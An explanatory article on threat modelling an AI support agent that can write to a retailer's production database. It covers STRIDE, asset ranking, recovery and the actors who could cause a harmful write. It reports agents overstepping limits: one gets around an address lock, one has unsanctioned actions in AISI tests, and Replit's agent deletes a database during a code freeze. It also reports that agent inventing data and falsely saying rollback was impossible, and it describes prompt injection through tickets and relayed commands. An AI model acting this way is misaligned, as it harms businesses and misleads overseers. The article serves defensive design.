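# Threat modelling an AI agent with write access to a production database

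## The example system and the questions a threat model asks

Threat modelling is the practice of studying a description of a system, often a diagram, to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. Software engineers use it mainly for security and privacy, and they try to do it early, while the system is still easy to change. It also applies to a newer kind of system, in which a language model can change records in the live database that a business runs on. Engineers call this the production database, to distinguish it from the copies they use for tests. A mistake in a test copy may waste an afternoon, but the same mistake in the production database can send a parcel to the wrong house or pay out money that nobody owed.

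### A retailer and its agent

The example is a fictional online retailer, and its numbers are illustrative. The retailer takes 40,000 orders a day and keeps its customers, orders, refunds and support tickets in one PostgreSQL database. An agent handles the support tickets. It reads what customers have written, runs code to investigate their complaints, corrects order records and issues refunds. It makes 400 writes a day, where a write is any change to live data, including deletion. The agent is semi-autonomous because staff must approve some of its actions in advance, while the others go ahead without human review.

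An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and issues its own tool calls. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, breaks the loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in the arguments. The model produces only text, so an ordinary program around it, called the host, reads the call and carries it out.

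The retailer runs the host, and any code the model writes, inside a container. A container is a type of sandbox, an isolated environment, with its own files and processes and only the network connections that the retailer opens. An MCP server, which runs outside the container, connects it to the database. The server offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host requests a list of tools from each server, with a name, a description and an argument schema for each tool. The host passes the list to the model and then forwards any calls the model makes. The retailer's server offers a single tool, which accepts and runs queries in SQL, the language that programs use to work with databases.

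The MCP server connects to the database under a role that the retailer created for the agent. A role is the identity to which PostgreSQL attaches privileges. According to PostgreSQL's *Database Roles*, a role can represent one user or a group, own tables, and grant other roles access to them. PostgreSQL checks each statement against the role's privileges, regardless of whether a model, a script or a person wrote the statement.

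A transaction is a group of database changes that takes effect all together or not at all. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob, which takes four updates because the totals of two bank branches have to change along with the two accounts. A commit makes all four updates permanent and visible to everyone at the same moment. A rollback, which is possible only before the commit, cancels them. PostgreSQL wraps any statement that arrives outside an explicit transaction in a transaction of its own and commits it as soon as it succeeds. Unless the agent or the MCP server opens a transaction, nobody can inspect a change and roll it back before it is committed.

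To recover from mistakes that do get committed, the retailer copies the database's files every night and continuously archives the change log, in which PostgreSQL records every change to those files. An administrator can then restore a nightly copy and replay the archived log up to a chosen moment. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes some limits of this method. The copy must be of the files themselves, because an ordinary export lacks the information that replay needs. The archive trails the live database slightly, because the server archives each segment of the log only when that segment is complete. A restoration also brings back everything on the database server, so an administrator can't use it to rewind a single order.

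### One refund, from ticket to commit

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the $30 back.

1. The web shop receives the message and stores it as a row in the tickets table.
2. The host, inside the container, fetches the ticket through the MCP server. It puts the text into a prompt, next to the retailer's own instructions and the list of tools.
3. The host sends the prompt to the model, which runs on the model provider's machines. The model answers with a tool call to look up the order. The host carries that out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing again. There may be several such rounds, perhaps with a short script that runs in the container and checks for earlier refunds on the same order.
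4. The model answers with a tool call that contains two SQL statements and the commands to begin and commit a transaction around them. One statement adds a $30 row to the refunds table, and the other marks the order as refunded.
5. The host parses the answer and checks whether refunds of this kind need approval. If they do, it holds the call until a member of staff has accepted it.
6. The host sends the call out of the container to the MCP server, which forwards the statements over its database connection, under the agent's role.
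7. PostgreSQL checks the role's privileges on both tables and runs the statements. At the commit it writes the changes to the log on disk and reports success.

A separate payments program then finds the new row and sends the money. A rollback at step 7 would have prevented the payment at no cost, but a minute later the retailer has to ask the customer to return the $30.

Most of the routine work happens in step 5, in the layer that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the runtime. It consists of the parser, the dispatcher that picks the tool, and the gate that checks permission. For *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, they audited the source code of agents that run on people's own computers. They argue that an agent can be unsafe even when each part is correct, for instance when the permission check comes after the action it was meant to stop. At the retailer, this would happen if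 the approval screen appeared after the host had already sent the call.

The refund also crosses several trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. The ticket crosses one when the customer's text enters the prompt, the tool call crosses another when it leaves the container, and the SQL crosses a third when it reaches the database. Zhang and colleagues ask the same questions about every boundary: what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. For the ticket, the answers are the customer's text, a payment, and the host.

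*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to a healthcare system that uses a language model. It divides the system into eight zones, treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path, and assumes that flows inside a zone are safe. That assumption keeps the analysis manageable, but it works poorly for a prompt. Nothing in the prompt separates the ticket from the retailer's instructions, so the model may treat a sentence from the ticket as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

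### Four questions

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough? Adam Shostack developed them while working on security at Microsoft and afterwards. An earlier version, which appears in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, opened with "What are you building?" *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) uses "What are we working on?" Shostack prefers this wording because "building" can encourage a team to analyse the whole system, including old parts that are expensive to change, when it could be looking at the part it is working on.

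For the retailer, the part being worked on is the agent, its container, the MCP server and the new role. This scope is sensible, but it omits the database tables, which are years old and were designed by people who knew every statement the shop's software would send. If no page of the shop ever let anyone edit the price on a past order, the designers had no reason to guard that column, and an agent with a general query tool can now reach it. The answer to the opening question therefore has to include every table the agent's role can access, however old.

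Teams usually answer this question with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists four kinds of element in such a diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows that connect them. In the example system, the customer is an external entity, the host and the MCP server are processes, and the database is a data store. The refund's seven steps follow the data flows.

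Shostack describes four ways to respond to a risk once the team knows what can go wrong. The retailer could mitigate the risk of wrong refunds by requiring approval, eliminate it by no longer letting the agent issue refunds, or transfer it by insuring against the loss. It could also accept that a few small refunds will be wrong, as long as someone has made that decision deliberately.

The last question has two current wordings. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, asks whether we did a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this wording helps beginners but prefers "good" because it is hard to say what would be enough. With an agent, the answer becomes outdated quickly. If the retailer switches to a newer model, the same ticket may produce different tool calls even though the retailer's own code hasn't changed.

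### Six types of threat

"What can go wrong?" is a broad question, and STRIDE is the best-known aid to answering it. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed it in *The threats to our products*, a memo to Microsoft's product teams. The name is an acronym of six types of threat. Shostack later taught Microsoft's developers using a chart that pairs each type with the security property it violates.

| Threat | Property violated | At the retailer |
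|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger files a ticket in a customer's name and collects the refund. |
| Tampering | Integrity | A correction meant for one order changes the address on every open order. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having approved a refund, and the log shows only the agent's role. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent copies one customer's address into another customer's ticket. |
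| Denial of service | Availability | A badly composed query locks the orders table and checkout stops. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Code in the container finds an administrator's password and connects with it. |

Several of these rows don't require an attacker. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system, and they reserve "attack" for the deliberate act of an intruder. An accidental error by the agent therefore belongs in the threat model as much as fraud does. Their description of tampering includes causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly, which covers a ticket whose text persuades the agent to issue a refund.

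Researchers disagree about whether six types are enough for agents. *ASTRIDE* (2025) argues that STRIDE is poorly equipped for them and adds a category for threats specific to AI. Zhang and colleagues used only four of the six. They left out denial of service because it cannot be observed in a source code audit, and repudiation because it concerns the integrity of logs and they were looking for other flaws. Those are good reasons for a code audit, but neither applies to the retailer. At 40,000 orders a day, a ten-minute lock on the orders table delays about 280 orders on average, and a log that does not distinguish between the agent and the person who approved its action is of little use in a dispute.

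The case for a seventh category seems weaker here, because the six types sort threats mostly by effect, and an agent introduces new causes rather than new effects. A refund that should never have gone out is tampering whether a fraudulent ticket, a model error or a bug in the host caused it.

### Requests that nobody wrote in advance

Before the agent, the retailer's staff used a refund page. A programmer wrote the page's SQL, with blanks for the order number and the amount. A reviewer could read those statements in a minute, and every refund the page made would have the same form. An administrator could then give the page's role only the privileges those statements needed. Threat modelling has long relied on the team being able to list the requests a component can send and ask what harm each one could do.

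No such list exists for the agent, because the model composes each request as it goes. The tool's schema does little to limit those requests. A schema can restrict some arguments to fixed values, such as the three units accepted by the weather tool in the Model Context Protocol's own sample. But the retailer's tool takes SQL as text, and a command to delete every order is as valid under that schema as a command to record a $30 refund.

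The retailer could replace the general tool with narrow ones, such as one that refunds a given order by a given amount. The forms of request would again be few enough to list on an index card, which is a real gain. But the agent would still differ from an ordinary application. The model would choose the order, the amount and the sequence of calls, partly based on text that strangers wrote, and the code it runs in the container could still take any form. Ordinary software also receives input that nobody foresaw, but a programmer wrote the rule that determines what it writes to the database in response, and other people can read and test that rule.

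Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that operators should treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This assumption applies even though nearly all of the agent's 400 writes a day may be correct, because a good average doesn't limit how harmful the worst write can be. The retailer cannot list what the agent will send, so it has to ask what any statement could do under the agent's role, and where something other than the model can still refuse it. The last such point before live data changes is the seam.

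## Ranking assets by the consequence of losing them

An asset is something whose loss, alteration or disclosure would cause harm. One definition under *asset* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms covers intangible things, such as a capability or a reputation, along with hardware and data. Under that definition, the people with a stake in the system decide what each asset is worth to them. The retailer's list therefore includes its orders table, its ability to take orders, and the right to delete its backups.

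The retailer can't give everything the agent's role can reach the same protection, so it needs to rank assets by consequence, meaning how much harm losing them would cause. Most of NIST's definitions of *risk* combine consequence with likelihood, which is how probable the loss is, but there are two reasons to leave likelihood out for now. First, nobody has a long record of how often this agent makes serious mistakes, and a new model could make any record obsolete. Second, likelihood depends on the controls, which the retailer hasn't chosen yet. If a good control lowered an asset's rank, someone could later cite the low rank as a reason to remove the control.

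Consequence also differs from sensitivity, which is how much harm disclosure would do. The price of a kettle is public on the shop's website, but a wrong price in the database costs the shop money with every sale.

### The FIPS 199 method

The US government has a standard way to rate consequences, known as FIPS 199. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) is mandatory for most federal systems, and private companies may use it too. An organisation considers each type of information it holds and asks what would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone discloses it), integrity (someone wrongly changes or destroys it) or availability (people can't get to it). Each answer is low, moderate or high:

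- **Low** means a limited adverse effect, such as minor financial loss.
- **Moderate** means a serious effect, such as significant financial loss, or significant harm to people that stops short of death or life-threatening injury.
- **High** means a severe or catastrophic effect. The organisation may be unable to perform one of its primary functions, or people may die.

The system as a whole then takes the highest rating under each heading. For the retailer, the result might look like this:

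| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund records | Low | High | Moderate |
| Order records | Moderate | High | High |
| Personal data | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | High | High |

A companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), reduces the three system ratings to one by taking the highest again, so the retailer's system is "high-impact". NIST does this because a failure of one of the three objectives usually affects the others. For example, a thief who steals an administrator's password can then change records and shut down the server.

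The single rating is for selecting baseline controls for the entire system, and it makes sense to secure a server for the most important thing on it. But the agent is already connected to the database, and the retailer has to decide which tables the agent may change and which changes need approval. A rating of "high" for everything in the database can't help with those decisions.

The separate ratings for each information type help a little more, but refund records and order records still tie on integrity. Passwords tie with both, because NIST requires password files to be protected at the level of the most critical information on the system. The definitions of the three levels cover how long an organisation's work would suffer, but not whether anyone could reverse a bad change or how long it might stay hidden. Both matter a great deal when an agent makes 400 writes a day.

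### Four questions that separate the assets

The retailer can order its assets by asking four questions about each one:

1. Can the retailer restore it?
2. How soon would someone notice the damage?
3. How many people would the damage affect?
4. Does the effect leave the database, as money or messages for example?

The last question is there because a restoration can remove a refund from the table, but the customer still has the $30.

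The ranking below is a judgement rather than a total of points for each answer, because in a total several mild answers could outweigh one permanent loss. A different retailer could reasonably swap some adjacent assets. The ranking covers only harm done through writes, which affects where personal data is placed.

| Asset, worst loss first | Restorable? | When would damage show? | People affected | What leaves the database |
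|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Backups and the right to delete them | No | At the next restoration | Everyone, if another loss follows | Nothing |
| 2. Credentials and privilege grants | Yes, by replacing them | Perhaps never | Anyone whose data they open | Access |
| 3. Refund and payment records | The rows, but not the money | Days or weeks | Often one per error | Money |
| 4. Order records | Mostly | Hours or days | One, or many thousands | Parcels |
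| 5. Personal data | Changes yes, disclosures no | Perhaps never | One, or every customer | Messages |
| 6. Audit log | In part | When someone needs it | Those in a dispute | Nothing |
| 7. Schema | Usually | Usually seconds | Every shopper, briefly | Nothing |
| 8. Availability | Yes | At once | Every shopper, briefly | Nothing |

**Backups** come first because the retailer depends on them to restore nearly every other asset. Replicas, the live copies of the database that take over when a machine fails, are no substitute because they repeat every change the main server makes. According to the documentation of Pigsty, a packaged version of PostgreSQL, a replica will copy an accidental table drop, while restoring from backups can undo one. After the loss of a whole site, restoring works only if the backup store has survived.

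Backups can also be missing for a long time before anyone finds out. On 31 January 2017 GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database server. According to InfoQ (2017), the daily backups weren't working, disk snapshots weren't running on the database machines, and the backups that should have been in Amazon's storage service were empty. An engineer happened to have made a snapshot six hours earlier, and without it GitLab would have lost more data.

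The right to delete backups should rank equally with the backups themselves, since anyone who holds it can destroy them. The archived change log is also worth stealing. PostgreSQL's manual warns administrators to restrict access to it because it contains effectively everything in the database.

**Credentials and privilege grants** rank next because whoever holds them can damage the assets further down. If the agent's role could grant privileges, one statement might give it write access to a table the retailer had closed to it. The change would look small, and the damage might follow weeks later. But an administrator can replace a password within minutes, unlike a backup, and can revoke a grant. Restoring the database also brings back old grants, but not the configuration files that control who can connect, because administrators edit those outside the database.

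**Refund and payment records** rank above orders because there is less time to fix an error. The payments program may send the money within a minute of the commit, whereas the retailer usually has some hours to correct a wrong address on an order before the parcel goes out. A single bad refund is a small loss, but one statement can add a refund for every order placed that day, which at $30 each comes to $1.2 million.

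**Order records** matter to more people and are easier to repair. Customers complain when a parcel doesn't arrive, and the warehouse may have its own list of what it sent. But some errors are much harder to notice than a missing parcel, so order records have the least stable position in the ranking.

**Personal data** ranks fifth because this ranking covers only writes, but its position is the most debatable. If the agent overwrites a customer's address, the retailer can restore the old one. A write can also disclose data, for instance if the agent copies an address into a stranger's ticket, but that would usually affect one person. No backup can make a disclosed address secret again, so the first question alone would put personal data at the top. A threat model that also covered everything the agent can read would have to consider disclosure of the whole customer table, and should rank personal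 data at least as high as refunds.

The **audit log** records who did what. NIST requires federal agencies to keep and protect such records, and to be able to trace each action to an individual user. The log ranks below backups because losing it mainly makes repairs slower and disputes harder to settle, while losing a backup can make other damage permanent. Staff could also reconstruct some of what happened from the host's and the MCP server's own logs. There is still a good case for ranking the log higher, because staff use it to find damage to everything else.

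The **schema** is the structure of the tables: their columns, data types and rules. If the agent removes a column that the shop uses, checkout fails within seconds and everyone notices. The retailer can recreate the structure from its source code, and the column's contents rank with the order records. But if the agent removes a rule that rejects any refund larger than the original order, nothing visibly breaks, and the loss ranks with the refund records.

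**Availability** ranks last because an outage is obvious and ends when staff fix it. The ten-minute lock that delayed about 280 orders left no wrong data, and many of those customers would have tried again. This ranking only holds for short outages. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from its book on running reliable systems, observes that if Gmail showed an empty mailbox for too long, users might believe their mail was gone, even if Google had lost nothing.

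### How a hospital's order would differ

Suppose a hospital used a similar agent to correct appointments and medication lists. The accuracy of drug and allergy records would come first, because an error in them could lead staff to give a patient the wrong drug or dose. Backups would drop below them, since restoring the records wouldn't undo the effects of a drug already given.

Availability would rise from last place to second. A doctor who can't open a patient's record for ten minutes may have to treat the patient without it, and under FIPS 199 a possible loss of life is enough for a "high" rating. NIST gives a comparable example from a power plant, where sensor data is rated high for integrity and availability but has no confidentiality impact.

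Personal data would move up as well, because a leaked diagnosis can do more harm than a leaked delivery address. Refund records would fall nearly to the bottom. Both organisations could run identical database software, so the ranking has to come from people who know what the data is for.

### Recovery point and recovery time

Even if the retailer can restore the data, the consequence of losing it depends on the recovery point and the recovery time. The recovery point is the latest past state to which the retailer can restore the data, so changes made after that point would be lost. The recovery time is how long the restoration takes.

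Planners usually set a target recovery time for each asset. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) defines the recovery time objective as the longest that part of a system can be unavailable before the effect on the rest of the organisation becomes unacceptable. It should normally be shorter than the total outage the business can tolerate, because staff may have to process data again once the system is running. Shorter targets cost more, because a mirrored system that takes over immediately is far more expensive than a backup tape.

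GitLab's accident illustrates both measures. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (GitLab, 2017) reports that the company lost changes made between 17:20 and midnight UTC, so its recovery point was six hours and forty minutes before midnight. GitLab estimated that the loss affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. InfoQ reported that the site came back roughly 18 hours after the database went down.

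The retailer can keep its recovery point much closer to the present by limiting how long the server waits before it archives a segment of the change log. A limit of a minute or so is reasonable, according to PostgreSQL's manual. At that setting, the retailer would lose about 28 orders if the database server's disk failed.

A bad write is harder to recover from than a failed disk. After a disk failure, the retailer wants to restore the latest state it can get, but after a bad write, that state contains the damage. The retailer has to restore the database to a point before the write and risks losing every change made since then.

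### Point-in-time restore, step by step

Suppose that at noon the agent tries to correct the address on one order and instead changes it on every open order. Nobody notices until six in the evening. The staff could then rewind the database to 11:59, following the procedure in PostgreSQL's manual:

1. They stop the server. From this moment the shop can't take orders.
2. They copy the damaged database to another disk. It contains the afternoon's orders, and possibly some log segments that the server hadn't archived yet.
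3. They delete the live files and put last night's copy in their place.
4. They remove the old log segments that came with that copy and add the unarchived ones from step 2.
5. They set 11:59 as the target and temporarily block ordinary users from connecting. The target has to be later than the moment when last night's copy finished.
6. They start the server. It fetches the archived log and repeats every change since the copy, in order, until it reaches the target.
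7. They inspect the data. If they chose the wrong moment, they start again.
8. They let users back in.

Step 6 can take a long time because the server must replay every change made since the nightly copy. The staff may also need several attempts to find the right moment, so PostgreSQL gives each restored history its own number, called a timeline, and includes it in the names of new log segments to keep them from overwriting the old ones. If the staff later decide the rewind was a mistake, they can still return to the original history from that afternoon.

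Other services offer less freedom in restoring data. Replit, which hosts applications and their databases, lets customers restore a production database to any second within a set window. After a restore, they can restore again to an earlier point but not a later one.

### What six hours cost

At 40,000 orders a day, the shop takes about 1,667 an hour. If orders arrive evenly, the six hours from noon to six contain

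1,667 × 6 ≈ 10,000 orders.

A rewind to 11:59 removes all of them to undo one statement. The real number is probably higher, since people shop more in the afternoon than in the early morning. The agent made only about 100 writes in that time, so nearly everything the rewind discards is unrelated to the agent. In a hospital, rewinding the same six hours would erase records of doses nurses had already given.

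To recover the 10,000 orders, the retailer's staff would need a script that reads them from the copy made in step 2 and adds them to the restored database. The orders should keep their old numbers, which customers already have in their confirmation emails. Replaying the change log alone wouldn't work, because the server repeats changes in sequence and would have to repeat the bad statement to reach the orders that came after it.

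If the payments program marks each refund as paid in the same database, the rewind also erases that afternoon's marks. A refund that was waiting at 11:59 and went out at 12:05 would appear to be waiting again, and the program might pay the customer twice. Staff should therefore keep the program off until they have compared the table with the bank's records.

For damage this narrow, it is usually better to leave the live database running. Staff can restore the 11:59 version to a second server and copy only the addresses back, which keeps the 10,000 orders. This method relies on a good audit log, because staff need to know which rows the agent changed and which of the affected customers have since corrected their own addresses.

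### A dropped table and a wrong price

Comparing two failures in the orders table is a useful test of the ranking. In one, the agent drops the whole table and someone notices within a minute. In the other, the price column has been slightly wrong for three weeks.

The dropped table is easier to recover from, though it looks like the worse accident. Every shopper sees an error and the retailer can't take orders, but the staff know exactly what happened and when. They can restore the database to the moment before the drop and lose at most a minute of other changes. If the work takes two hours, the retailer misses about 3,300 orders. At $30 each, that is roughly $100,000 in sales, though some customers will return to order the same evening.

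Suppose the database fills the price column for each new order using a stored formula. Three weeks ago the agent changed the formula in response to a complaint about rounding, and every price since then has been 1 percent too low, which is 30 cents on a $30 order. No customer complains about being undercharged, and the shop works normally.

The loss is $12,000 a day, or $252,000 after three weeks. Slides from a 2021 conference of USENIX, an association for computing professionals, call this kind of damage a "slow bleed". It can go unnoticed for weeks or months because each day's effect is hard to detect, although the total becomes large.

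Backups are of little use here. Restoring one would discard 840,000 orders without collecting the missing 30 cents from anyone. If the error is uniform, staff can calculate the right prices without a backup. If it affects only some products, they will want an older copy to compare with, and they may not have one. Replit's restore window, for example, is seven days by default and 28 at most.

The ranking should list the existence of order records and their accuracy as separate assets. Missing orders are obvious and the retailer can restore them, so their loss belongs near availability at the bottom of the ranking. Wrong orders can remain in the table for weeks while the shop charges customers based on them, so order accuracy belongs in fourth place. The price column determines what each customer pays, so it belongs in third place with the refund and payment records.

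## Who or what can cause a harmful write

The retailer can use the ranking to see which losses would hurt most, but it also needs to know who or what could cause them. An actor is a person, program or model that can start or shape a harmful write, with or without intent. The retailer's agent starts a write when it issues a refund. A customer whose message persuades the agent to issue one only shapes the write, but the retailer still pays the refund.

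It helps to describe each actor by its access, capability and intent. Access is where the actor can put something into the system, for example through a ticket, a software package or a database password. Capability is what it can do from there, which depends on its skill, its knowledge of the system and how many attempts it can make. Intent is whether it means to cause the harm.

A harmful write requires access and capability, but not intent. In SQL, an UPDATE statement without a WHERE clause changes every row of a table, and the damage is the same whether the clause was left out by accident or on purpose. The agent's own mistakes may well be the most common cause of harm. If one write in a thousand is wrong, an agent that makes 400 writes a day makes nearly three bad ones a week.

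Intent still affects what the actor does next. Someone who wants to steal will look for the most valuable asset within reach, hide the change and try again after a refusal, whereas a mistake can affect any asset, and the actor usually doesn't try to hide it. The retailer should record intent where it can, but it should list well-meaning actors too.

### One statement, three senders

Suppose a customer buys a $270 coffee machine and a $30 water filter in one order, and returns the filter. The refunds table holds a pending refund of $30. PostgreSQL then receives this statement under the agent's role:

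`UPDATE refunds SET amount = 300 WHERE order_id = 81726;`

This could happen in at least three ways. The agent may have mistaken the order total for the price of the filter. The customer may have put a sentence in the ticket that the model treated as an instruction to refund the whole order. Or a dishonest employee, whose friend placed the order, may have asked the agent to raise the amount.

PostgreSQL receives the same request text from the same role over the same connection each time. All three requests succeed or fail together, depending on whether the role may update the refunds table. A rule capping refunds at the order total would allow all three, because the order came to exactly $300, while a rule capping them at the price of the returned item would block all three. If an employee logged in personally, the request would come from a different role, to which PostgreSQL could apply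 different privileges, but it still couldn't distinguish an honest correction from a theft.

The retailer can therefore choose many of its controls without knowing which actor to expect, but not all of them, because the three actors respond differently to a refusal. A threshold, for example, works better against mistakes than against people who know where it is. Suppose staff must approve any refund above $100. The mistaken agent has no reason to stay under the limit, so its $300 refund goes to a person who may spot the error. The employee, who knows the limit, can ask for $95 on each of three orders, and a dishonest customer can discover the limit by filing a few tickets.

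The clean-up also depends on the cause. After a mistake, staff should look for other refunds where the agent confused the two prices. After a manipulation, they should search the other tickets for similar text, and after a fraud, they should review everything else that employee requested. Staff can't work out which search to make from the database's record of the statement, so they need the host's log of the ticket, the prompt and the employee's request.

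### The actors around the retailer's agent

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five classes of adversary: an outsider with no special access, someone who controls content that the agent reads, a supplier of a component, an insider or developer, and an outside service that an attacker has taken over. They count a developer's errors as well as deliberate misuse. Their list has no class for a model that goes wrong on its own, so the retailer has to add one.

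| Actor | What it can start or shape | Assets within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who configures the agent | Every later write, through the prompt, tools and role | Potentially all of them |
| Authorised user | Tasks for the agent, and approvals | Refunds, orders, personal data |
| Outsider who submits text | The agent's response to a ticket | The same, but only through the agent |
| Agent that errs | Any statement its role permits | Refunds, orders, personal data, availability |
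| Agent that exceeds its authority | The same, and any other route it finds | The same, plus credentials and what they open |
| Suppliers of tools, packages and models | Code near the database, or the tool calls themselves | Credentials, and all that the agent's role can change |
| Other agents | Requests that resemble internal work | Refunds, orders |
| Insiders with their own access | Statements that bypass the agent | Whatever their roles permit, including the audit log |
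| Hosting provider | Changes to whole servers and storage volumes | Backups, availability, all stored data |

**The operator** rarely issues a harmful statement but decides which ones are possible. Fortune (2026) describes how a programmer named Grigorev lost a production system after a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Because of the mistake, the automation could not distinguish real resources from those that were safe to delete, and the agent erased the live system instead of the duplicates. Grigorev restored the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make and execute changes from start to finish. In a threat model, this write has two actors, because the agent ran the deletion and the operator's setup had pointed it at the wrong target.

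**An authorised user** at the retailer is a support worker who gives the agent tasks and approves some of its actions. A vague request can do a lot of damage. For example, "Clear this customer's old orders" might mean archiving, cancelling or deleting them. The user may also gain power through the agent. The old refund page let support staff take only a few fixed actions, but a worker who can ask the agent to run any SQL statement can in effect change anything the agent's role can.

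**An outsider** has the least access but can make the most attempts, because anyone with an email address can open a ticket. Some outsiders will cause harm by accident. A customer might paste in an old email thread that ends with "please cancel everything", and the agent might act on it.

**The agent** appears twice in the table because it can make an error or exceed its authority to finish a task. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a manager's approval would have made the write acceptable. Refunding the coffee machine along with the filter would be wrong even with approval, so it is an error. But suppose the shop locks an order's address once the parcel is packed, and a customer asks for a correction. The agent changes the order's status back to "unpacked", edits the address and restores the status. The new address is right, and a manager might have agreed to the change, but the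 agent exceeded its authority because nobody gave it permission to get around the lock.

Current agents sometimes exceed their scope. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, though AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior", a fitting name for an agent that grants a request by means the person never had in mind.

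**Suppliers** differ in how close their code runs to the database. A malicious package that the agent installs runs inside the container and can reach only what the container can reach. A malicious update to the MCP server is worse, because the server runs outside the container and holds the password for the agent's role. The model's provider is also a supplier, and its machines produce every tool call, so anyone who controlled them could send any statement to the retailer's host. An honest provider can also cause a harmful write by replacing the model with a new version.

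**Other agents** become a risk once the retailer runs more than one. A warehouse agent might report that a parcel came back and ask for a refund, and the support agent might give that message more weight than a customer's. An outsider who can influence the warehouse agent may therefore reach the refunds table through it. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in agents and found that all of them carried out harmful commands passed on by another agent, though some had refused the same commands when they came by other routes. The models date from July 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason not to treat internal messages as safe.

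**Insiders and the hosting provider** can cause a harmful write without the agent. A database administrator can change the orders table directly and may be able to edit the audit log afterwards. If the retailer rents its servers, the provider's staff and systems can delete a disk or a backup without going through PostgreSQL. These actors belong in the threat model because they can reach the highest-ranked assets, and because an agent that found one of their passwords could misuse their access.

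### The confused deputy

The outsider is the hardest of these actors to place, because PostgreSQL would refuse their direct connection, yet they can still change a refund by tricking the agent. Security engineers call a program that is tricked into using its own authority for someone else a confused deputy. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, following an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates the accident to 1977.

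Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The accident happened as follows:

1. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.
2. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
3. The company's billing records were in the same system directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file.
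4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission and allowed it.
5. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler had it only because it needed to write its statistics. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, with no way to state which one it was using for a given request.

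The retailer's agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The retailer gives it write access through the database role, but the request comes from a customer who has no such access. When the agent issues the UPDATE, PostgreSQL checks the agent's role but has no information that a customer's words led to the statement. The compiler at least received the file name as a separate input, whereas the agent receives the customer's words in the same prompt as the retailer's instructions.

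Hardy also observes that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The retailer could make the same mistake without changing any code. Putting ticket text into a prompt is fairly harmless while the agent can only draft replies for staff to send. Once an administrator gives the role write access to the refunds table, the same code lets strangers influence payments.

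Tymshare's first repair let the compiler choose between its two authorities before each request, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. Under that design, the user hands the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who knows the billing file's name but has no right to the file has no capability to hand over.

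Semgrep, a security company, recommends capabilities for AI agents. With this approach, the retailer could issue a token with each ticket that permits refunds only on the logged-in customer's orders. A ticket that asked for money from someone else's order would then fail, however the model interpreted it. This would remove a large class of attacks, but a customer who lied about the kettle arriving cracked would still have a valid token for their own order. An agent that handles several tickets at once might also use the wrong token, so the retailer would have to give it one ticket's token at a time.

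### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 an agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. Lemkin was building an application on Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Most of what the public knows comes from his posts on X, which much of the press coverage repeats.

In *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, Gil follows the posts from 11 July, when Lemkin set out to build a working application in 30 days. By the fourth day, Replit's agent was overwriting parts of the application and adding invented people to the data. Lemkin then told it to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software or its data. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the database during the freeze. Fortune reported that the lost records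 covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. Replit's rollback feature returns a whole project to an earlier checkpoint, unlike a database transaction rollback. The agent replied that rollback couldn't restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post from the next day: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

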